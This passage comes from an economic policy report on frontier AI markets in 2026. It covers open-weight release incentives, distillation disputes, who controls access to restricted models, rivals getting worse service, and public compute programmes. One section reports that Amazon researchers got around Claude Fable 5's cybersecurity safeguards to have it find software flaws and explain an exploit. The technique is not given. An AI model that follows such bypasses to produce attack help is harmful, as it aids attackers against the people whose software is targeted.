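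Popular models can become standards. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to figures cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek built one of its own models on Qwen, and the same training software works with both, so Alibaba's openness made it easier for customers to adopt a competitor's model.

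Governments may want open release for their own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report published in November, calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and capital. It adds that Chinese companies have begun to turn that dependence into revenue. The commercial motives above could produce much the same behaviour without a state plan. In France, Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, giving European customers a large model they can run without an American or Chinese supplier.

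Developers can also change their minds, and Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI now all mix open and closed models. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own apps and an API. By December, Amazon was comparing Ergo with an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open, so Meta hadn't abandoned open release altogether. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. OpenAI became more open in August 2025, when it added the open-weight gpt-oss models to its range, but it kept its flagship closed.

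### A formal model of openness

Xu and colleagues study this choice with three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its model, and a deployer, such as the maker of the contract-review program, adapts it for its users. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at a low fee.

Openness, η, stands for everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. Adapting the application to quality Q costs the deployer *c*Q²/(1 + η). The deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the incumbent a fee of *w*. Its most profitable quality, which also determines how much people use the application, is

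Q = (1 + η)(θ − *w*)/(2*c*)

Greater openness therefore brings the incumbent more business in the first period. Its cost comes in the second, because the published tools also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. What holds the deployer back is its experience with the incumbent's model, whose value depends on a number *k*. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

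*k*Q ≥ η

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. Under "Harvest", it opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. Under "Dominate", it charges a low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that it can still be fairly open.

The table uses the main numerical example from Xu and colleagues, in which θ is 5, *c* is 1, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can't exceed 1.5. Welfare is the three companies' total profit plus the benefit to users.

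| Value of experience (*k*) | Incumbent's best strategy | Fee | Openness | Welfare | Welfare if the law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 58 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

When *k* is 0.26, the legal requirement lowers total welfare. Full openness makes the entrant so attractive that the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so the incumbent has no reason to keep its fee low and raises it to 2.5. Welfare falls by 13 in the first period and rises by only 8 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

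The trap exists mathematically, but only in about the top 4 percent of the range of *k* that the example allows. At lower values of *k*, requiring openness helps or makes no difference. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other models. That is a reason to study rules that make such experience portable, though Xu and colleagues don't test any.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. In another of their examples, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit of use leads some incumbents to raise their fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and become less open. After the subsidy, the deployer pays 2 instead of 0.8.

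These results apply better to documentation and tools than to weights, because Xu and colleagues leave out rival hosts and customers who run the model themselves. If the law forced the incumbent to publish its weights, another host could sell the same model for less than 2.5, which would weaken the trap. They also hold the quality of the models fixed, so they can't show whether a developer that had to publish its weights would still pay to train the next model. Existing laws don't require developers to publish weights. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require them to disclose information, some of it only to authorities or business customers.

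### How far behind are open-weight models?

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

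The lag has widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at about three months. It is larger for some skills. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

Amazon's figures for Ergo show how much the answer depends on the test. The first column of scores covers software engineering, the second scientific work, and the third a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses.

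| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

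Two open-weight models beat both closed ones on the public software test but lose badly on the other two tests. Amazon chose the tests and ran most of them, but it had little reason to make closed models look better than Ergo. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and the results on Amazon's private tasks fit that finding. A gap measured at four months could therefore be nearly eight. Part of the difference between public and private results may come from hosts that run open-weight models badly, since people with private tests often avoid sending them to the Chinese developers.

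### Do open-weight models lower prices and widen use?

According to Vercel's figures for June 2026, the average token from an open-weight model cost at most about one-fourteenth as much as one from Anthropic. This comparison overstates the savings if customers send harder work to Anthropic.

A cheaper model can take business from a better one without matching its performance. On Amazon's private tasks, Ergo succeeded 65 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 85 percent of the time, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and failures are easy to spot. A company that tries Ergo first pays 10 cents for every task and another dollar to run Opus on the 35 percent that fail. That averages 45 cents per task and leaves Opus with about a third as much work.

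Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this kind of competition became serious in the summer of 2026. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The House committee also found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, mainly because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as frontier models, though it admits that much of this use is hard to track.

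The effect on closed models' prices is less certain. In Du's price data, economy models became steadily cheaper while flagships did not. This pattern would fit with open-weight models pushing prices down mostly at the lower end of the market, but better chips and software could also have produced it.

### Does openness just move the concentration?

Sceptics object that free open-weight models leave customers dependent on the same few chip and cloud companies. Suppose a closed model costs customers 5 cents per request, of which 2 cents pays for computing. If an equally good open-weight model becomes available and hosts compete, the price falls to a little over 2 cents. Owners of chips and data centres then collect almost the whole price instead of 40 percent. If lower prices triple the number of requests, they also collect three times as much money.

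The sceptics are therefore right about where the money goes, but the customer pays less than half as much per request and no longer depends on one developer. An open model removes the developer's margin without increasing the chip company's share of the chip market. During a shortage, though, the extra demand could let chip companies raise their prices and take part of the saving.

Customers also remain dependent on whoever trains the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall further behind newer models every month. Open weights spread control most durably when several developers can afford to keep releasing good models.

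### Catching up by distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model whose weights it can't download. The developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, then trains its own model to give similar ones. Because the stronger model already produces good answers, the developer can improve its own model with less computing and research. At $10 per million answer tokens, even 10 billion tokens would cost only $100,000.

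OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing ones. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of breaking such rules on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call this extraction, known as distillation, the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper.

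China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, also complain that the agencies published no evidence.

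The advisory names the models each company used but gives readers little way to check this. One of its dates is also wrong or at least careless. According to the advisory, DeepSeek was distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found companies using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits better with Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, since a model that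 only imitated others would rarely outperform them.

American developers are now making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's measures in October included restricting users' ability to alter a conversation's history. The chip rule followed in November. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model may slip from November to 2027 and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Those delays would widen the gap, but they wouldn't show how much distillation had mattered, because the Chinese developers lost access to chips at about the same time.

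### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Listing DeepSeek would restrict American sales to it but wouldn't remove the copies of its models that Americans already have. Zhou describes a narrower approach, in which officials keep Chinese models out of government purchasing, encourage technical defences against distillation and support American alternatives.

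The White House also exempts American open-weight models from its plan for voluntary testing of advanced models before release (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, though officials could add open-weight models if they become much more capable. The exemption spares developers of open-weight models a possible delay, but it also means the government might not test these models before a release that nobody can reverse.

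Support for open weights has limits. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The House committee wants the government to help "Build the American Alternative" because it found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

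Abroad, the Chinese government defends releasing models openly, and according to the House committee, it pays for some open releases at home. It doesn't seem to require open release, since Alibaba is free to keep some of its models closed. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models, but companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot decide whether to release the weights of their next models.

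## Who decides who may use the strongest models, and on what terms?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose its customers and change their terms for as long as it runs the model. It can reserve the model for its own staff, offer it to selected organisations, or sell it to everyone with limits on what the model will do. Anthropic took the last two approaches in 2026, and the US government intervened in both cases.

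### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer may hold a model back because it seems unsafe to sell or because there aren't enough chips to serve customers. The developer may also want its own researchers to have a tool that rivals lack, and that motive gets stronger as AI does more AI research.

Outsiders have little say in who may use the strongest models. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the US government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A developer that never plans to release a model doesn't reach this pre-release step, though it may volunteer the model for assessment during development.

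### Selected customers: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), chip companies (Nvidia and Broadcom), security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

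Anthropic chose the recipients, which included its investors Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since any sensible list of defenders would include companies that run so much of the world's software.

The White House soon told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). A month later, after talks with the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

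Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criteria for this second group. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria make sense for protecting the public, but they favour large suppliers. A software company with 10,000 users wouldn't qualify, even if a larger competitor did. About 200 organisations had such tools, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need them.

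### General sale with limits: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the safeguards in place. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told.

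Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that classifiers sent requests to Opus 4.8 instead in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The effect varied widely between customers because most biology and chemistry requests were among those sent to Opus 4.8. A law firm might never notice the limits, while a biotechnology company could rarely use the model it was paying for. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests and planned to give selected biologists fuller access.

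By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through standing verification programmes, but Anthropic still decides who is approved.

### Washington starts approving customers

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both new models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

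The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

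The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That is a much vaguer test than whether Amazon's technique still worked. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

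OpenAI faced a similar intervention before its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 such partners. OpenAI described the process as sharing customers' names and getting the government's feedback (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a memo to staff, saying the government was "approving access customer by customer" (The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*).

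The restrictions ended in early July. A White House official then denied having given OpenAI clearance, saying the company had never needed any (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The June executive order supports the official's legal position, since it says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best model off the market, so the request would have been hard to refuse. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

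Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and developers can work with the government to choose who gets early access. Officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August but didn't publish it. The public and much of the industry therefore don't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access, according to Fortune (2026).

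Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the review framework secret helps the companies that have read the rules. They can plan a release around the thresholds, while a newcomer has to guess them. Secrecy could also affect competition among customers. A bank that gets a new model a month early can repair its software before other banks have seen it, and those banks may not know how to apply for early access.

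### What the contract can do

Access on poor terms may be worth little. The table shows how Anthropic's prices for its strongest models changed. The last column gives the cost of checking a 20,000-token program for flaws and writing a 1,000-token report.

| Model | Who may use it | Price per million prompt tokens | Price per million answer tokens | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants | $25 | $125 | 62.5 cents |
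| Fable 5 | General public, with safeguards | $10 | $50 | 25 cents |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 | 20 cents |
| Mythos 5.2, fast mode | Vetted organisations | $16 | $80 | 40 cents |

Anthropic softened the first price by committing up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 160 million such checks.

Price matters most to companies that build applications on a model whose developer sells a competing application. Suppose the developer charges $200 a month for its own coding app and includes tokens that would cost an outside company $300. An outside company that matches the offer loses $100 a month on each customer, even if its app is better. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

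Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period. For a week after Fable 5 returned in July, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. Customers who pay by the token usually have limits too, and an application company that reaches its limit has to turn its own users away or send them to another model.

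Providers can also sell faster service as a separate product. Fast mode doubles the price of Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If an app's users expect immediate answers, its maker may have to pay the higher price to keep up with competitors.

Restrictions by country make a supplier less dependable for foreign customers, and a European power company, for example, can't remove that risk by paying more. In June, American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government.

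Like OpenAI, Anthropic bans distillation, and Fable 5's classifiers now help enforce the ban. The ban makes it harder to copy a model without its safeguards, and it protects Anthropic from competition. The classifiers could mistakenly flag a customer that collects thousands of answers for ordinary testing.

Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days to look for misuse. It promises not to train on them and admits that the policy has hurt its goodwill with customers. An application company that competes with Anthropic has an extra reason to object, because its prompts may reveal how its product works. Anthropic plans to let large customers store the data on their own systems instead.

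### When poorer service to a rival pays

A developer that sells both a model and an application has a reason to give competing applications worse service. Suppose it earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding app and $5 from each user of a rival app that runs on its model. If it slows its service to the rival and 100 people stop using the rival's app, it loses $500 a month. It gains $800 if 40 of them move to its own app, but only $200 if 10 do and the rest choose apps that run on other models. In this example, slowing the rival is profitable only if more than a quarter of the lost users switch to the developer's app.

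Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, develops this trade-off into a formal model. One developer sells access to its AI model and competes with several identical application companies. The quality of each app is

Q = α*q* + (1 − α)*e*

where *q* is the quality of the service the app gets from the AI model, including its speed and reliability, and *e* is the work its maker puts into the app. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the service matters. Customers weigh quality against price when they choose an app.

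The developer gives its own app service of quality *q*ᵤ and gives each rival *q*ᵣ. At the most profitable choice, the gap between them is

*q*ᵤ − *q*ᵣ = (1/γ) × {α*m*S[(1 − S) + *s*] − *p*ρη/*q*ᵣ}

Here *m* is the profit the developer makes on each user of its own app, S is that app's market share and *s* is each rival's share. The first part inside the braces is what the developer gains by making its own app better than its rivals' apps. The second part is what it loses in access fees when rivals leave. That loss depends on the fee *p*, the probability ρ that a rival is in the market, and η, the percentage by which that probability falls when service gets 1 percent worse. γ is the cost of good service.

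For example, if α = 0.8, *m* = 2, S = 0.5, *s* = 0.1, *p* = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, and market shares stay fixed, the developer gives its own app a service quality of 0.40.

| How readily rivals leave (η) | Service to rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.41 | None in the developer's favour |

A developer gains most from discriminating against rivals when its own app is very profitable, access fees are low and rivals have no alternative supplier. Besides slowing rivals' service, discrimination leads them to make fewer improvements to their apps, because a rival with fewer customers earns less from each one.

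Besanson adds three variations. A developer may treat everyone equally until application companies have built their software around its model, then let service decline until leaving is barely worth the expense. If it runs an assistant that passes users' requests to other services, it may favour its own services, especially when users can't easily tell how the assistant chooses. It may also keep a stronger model from its rivals altogether, which gives it an advantage until it releases the model or somebody else catches up.

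The formula's largest simplification is that it assumes only one developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong models, and many programmers can easily switch between them. The formula allows for this only through η, which groups together companies that close and companies that change suppliers. It therefore fits best where an app depends on features that only one developer offers.

Besanson also estimates the gap for real companies, but those figures don't follow from the formula. With the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, *m* = 0.4, γ = 1 and 20 equal rivals), the first part inside the braces can't exceed 0.084 at any market share, yet the reported gap is 0.27. Besanson calls the estimates illustrative. The basic trade-off doesn't depend on them, but they are too unreliable to support the paper's ranking of companies or its central estimate that discrimination costs society $66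 billion a year.

### Have developers discriminated?

The clearest case of a provider deciding who may use its models came in mid-2025, when Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a popular coding app, from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company in that position. Anthropic therefore denied a customer its model because of who might own it. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders instead. Anthropic's own coding app, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf, but the case doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to promote Claude Code.

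There is much less evidence of worse service. Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over outside coding tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving its chips to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of chips or a change in how people used the model could also have caused the complaints.

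Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 points the other way. It gave API customers full access from the first day, but planned to remove the model from its own flat-fee subscriptions two weeks later. API customers pay for every token, so treating them well also served Anthropic's commercial interests. According to Besanson's figures, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business and API sales, which gives it a strong reason to keep those customers happy.

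Claude Security, an Anthropic product that checks software for flaws, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security companies can use that model only with Anthropic's approval, so Anthropic judges applications from companies whose products may compete with its own. It could benefit as much from approving a competitor slowly as from rejecting it. Anthropic hasn't shut out every competitor, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners.

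An auditor could test for unequal service by spending several months sending identical requests through a developer's own app and its API at the same times of day. Besanson warns that this comparison is imperfect, because the app may store earlier answers or have extra tools. Even so, a chip shortage would not easily explain a delay that kept appearing only for competitors.

### Should the law require equal treatment?

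Ramzanali and Wheeler would prohibit AI developers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality. A developer could still sell its own applications, but it couldn't cut off a customer for competing with it or use the customer's data to copy the customer's product. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare these rules with the duties that American law placed on railroads and on telegraph and telephone companies.

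Besanson's narrower proposal, "Neutral Inference", would apply only where customers depend heavily on a developer that competes with them, switching is expensive, and there is evidence of unequal treatment. The developer would have to provide similar service to its own and outside apps, keep records of how its assistant chooses between services, and offer fair terms to similar customers. It could reserve a stronger model for selected customers if it published its reasons, admitted everyone with a comparable need, and explained what would lead to a wider release.

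Common-carrier rules would go furthest, by requiring a developer to serve anyone willing to pay a reasonable price. Under the other proposals, a developer that must treat all outside customers equally might stop selling to outsiders and keep its best model for its own apps. Common-carrier rules would close that loophole, but a regulator would also have to supervise prices, because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty to sell by charging more than anyone would pay. Supervising prices is difficult when models and costs change every few months.

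Safety is the strongest objection to a simple duty to serve everyone. Project Glasswing relied on treating customers differently, and a rule that gave criminals the same access as hospitals would be absurd. The harder problem is that a developer can use safety as an excuse. Besanson's conditions help because an outsider can check whether the developer applied its published criteria to competitors and partners alike. In Besanson's view, Anthropic met those conditions in April, partly because Google and Microsoft were among the recipients.

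Scarce capacity is easier to deal with. If a developer can answer 90 million requests a day, but its own app needs 60 million and its rivals together need another 60 million, equal treatment could mean giving each side 45 million. Rivals might exaggerate their needs to get more, so a fair rule would base shares on past use or paid reservations. It would also have to let the developer charge more for guaranteed capacity, as long as it charged its own app the same price in its accounts.

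Developers can also argue that they need profits from applications to pay for training. Besanson partly accepts this and would allow small differences in service, suggesting a tolerance of 10 to 15 percent, though that figure doesn't come from Besanson's model. A ban on cutting off or slowing rivals because they compete would leave most of the incentive to invest, since developers could still charge for their models and profit from better apps.

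Such a ban would have covered a case like Windsurf's without forcing Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It would work better if developers also published how many organisations apply for their restricted models, how many they accept and how long decisions take, with separate figures for applicants that compete with them.

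## What can governments change by building or buying AI?

Governments can also enter the market themselves. They can pay for computing power, train a model, buy shares in a company, or set conditions when they buy AI services.

### Public computing power

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Who may use them | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Pooled from public supercomputers and private partners | Researchers, students and educators | Working |
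| EU AI factories | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027, including supercomputers | Up to 25,000 H100-equivalents at each of 19 sites | Start-ups, smaller companies, researchers and public bodies | Partly working |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which about €1 billion is firm | At least 75,000 at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three | The same groups, plus large companies | Bidding stage |
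| UK AI Research Resource | £225 million for its largest machine, Isambard-AI | 5,448 on Isambard-AI | Researchers and smaller companies | Working, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | More than 38,000 by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies | Working |

The American programme began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot and is now becoming permanent, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). It has supported more than 800 research projects, Executive Gov reports. Researchers apply for a share of the pooled resources through a monthly allocation rather than a grant competition, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026).

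The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run the operations centre with a partner in Texas. Its $35 million can't fund research or new equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could, it would buy only about 1,000 H100s at their original price. The programme therefore relies partly on contributions from private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A separate $100 million programme will start with ten regional computing hubs, according to Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026).

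The British government owns supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol and gives free time on them to projects it selects through open calls. India instead pays up to 40 percent of the bill when an approved user rents chips from a private cloud company. In 2025, these users paid an average of about 75 US cents per chip-hour, compared with the roughly $5.30 that Anthropic was paying SpaceX, though for different chips.

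Europe's AI factories are mostly upgrades of public supercomputers. Germany's JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful computers. France's Alice Recoque won't arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), although in July the same EU supercomputing body had listed it among its deployed machines.

### How the EU plans to pay for gigafactories

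The gigafactories are meant to be several times larger, and none exists yet. Bidding for the three largest sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027, because some member states need more time to commit money. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia and three other companies are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic site. The sites should open by mid-2028.

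Private companies, not the EU, must raise the money to build AI gigafactories. In return, the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's share is capped at 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and that member states must at least match it. If the equipment costs €3 billion, the EU can promise up to €510 million. With an equal sum from member states, the operator has €1.02 billion of guaranteed sales to show its lenders.

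This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but it favours bidders that can already raise billions.

The money also comes in two phases. According to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the EU can contribute up to €100 million to each smaller site in the first phase and €400 million in the second. For each larger site, the limits are €200 million and €800 million. That adds up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, but the second phase depends on an EU budget that member states haven't agreed. In the first phase, a smaller site needs only as many chips as Europe's largest AI factory has today, and a larger site up to twice as many. If that factory has 25,000, the seven sites would open with about 250,000 chips in total, compared with the 600,000 promised in the full plan.

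### What 100,000 chips can do

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have had 0.5 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using 17 times that site's capacity. All seven gigafactories at full size would have had 3 percent of that world total, but they won't open until 2028. If the total keeps tripling each year, it will pass 300 million by then, and the seven sites would have about half a percent of it even if each of their chips were worth 2.5 H100s.

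One site could still train a large model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If the chips do useful work 40 percent of the time, a 90-day training run (7.8 million seconds) provides

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 30 times the 10²⁵ operations that *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) uses as a rough mark of a frontier model. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that mark, in March 2023, but the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.4-fold a year. If that continued, a frontier model in mid-2028 would need nearly 80 times what the site could provide in 90 days. Newer chips would narrow the gap and the trend may slow, but a single site is unlikely to put Europe at the frontier.

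It could do far more for people who adapt existing models. Singapore's public SEA-LION project used about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages. A site with 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day, enough for about 30 such projects. At roughly $5.30 per chip-hour, the rate Anthropic was paying SpaceX, each project would cost about $400,000.

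### Apertus, a publicly built model

Switzerland showed that a small country can also train a model from scratch. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the project's start to Switzerland's new public supercomputer, Alps, which had 11,000 Nvidia chips. Training the largest version took about 6 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 4,096 chips.

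At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate the published cost of its V3 model, that comes to $12 million. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, a whole project takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as the final run, so the full computing bill might have been between $14 million and $48 million, before salaries.

Apertus is more open than most open-weight models because its makers also published how they trained it and used only public data. They aimed to stay close to the best open models and do especially well in neglected languages, and didn't try to beat OpenAI. Nobody in the Swiss government has to use it. Apertus therefore adds little competition at the frontier, but other countries can copy the method or build on the model.

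SEA-LION's developers trained the first version from scratch because the licence of Meta's original LLaMA model ruled out commercial use. Once better models were available under permissive licences, they adapted those instead. They later shrank their largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region couldn't afford to run the bigger one.

### Should a government buy or build?

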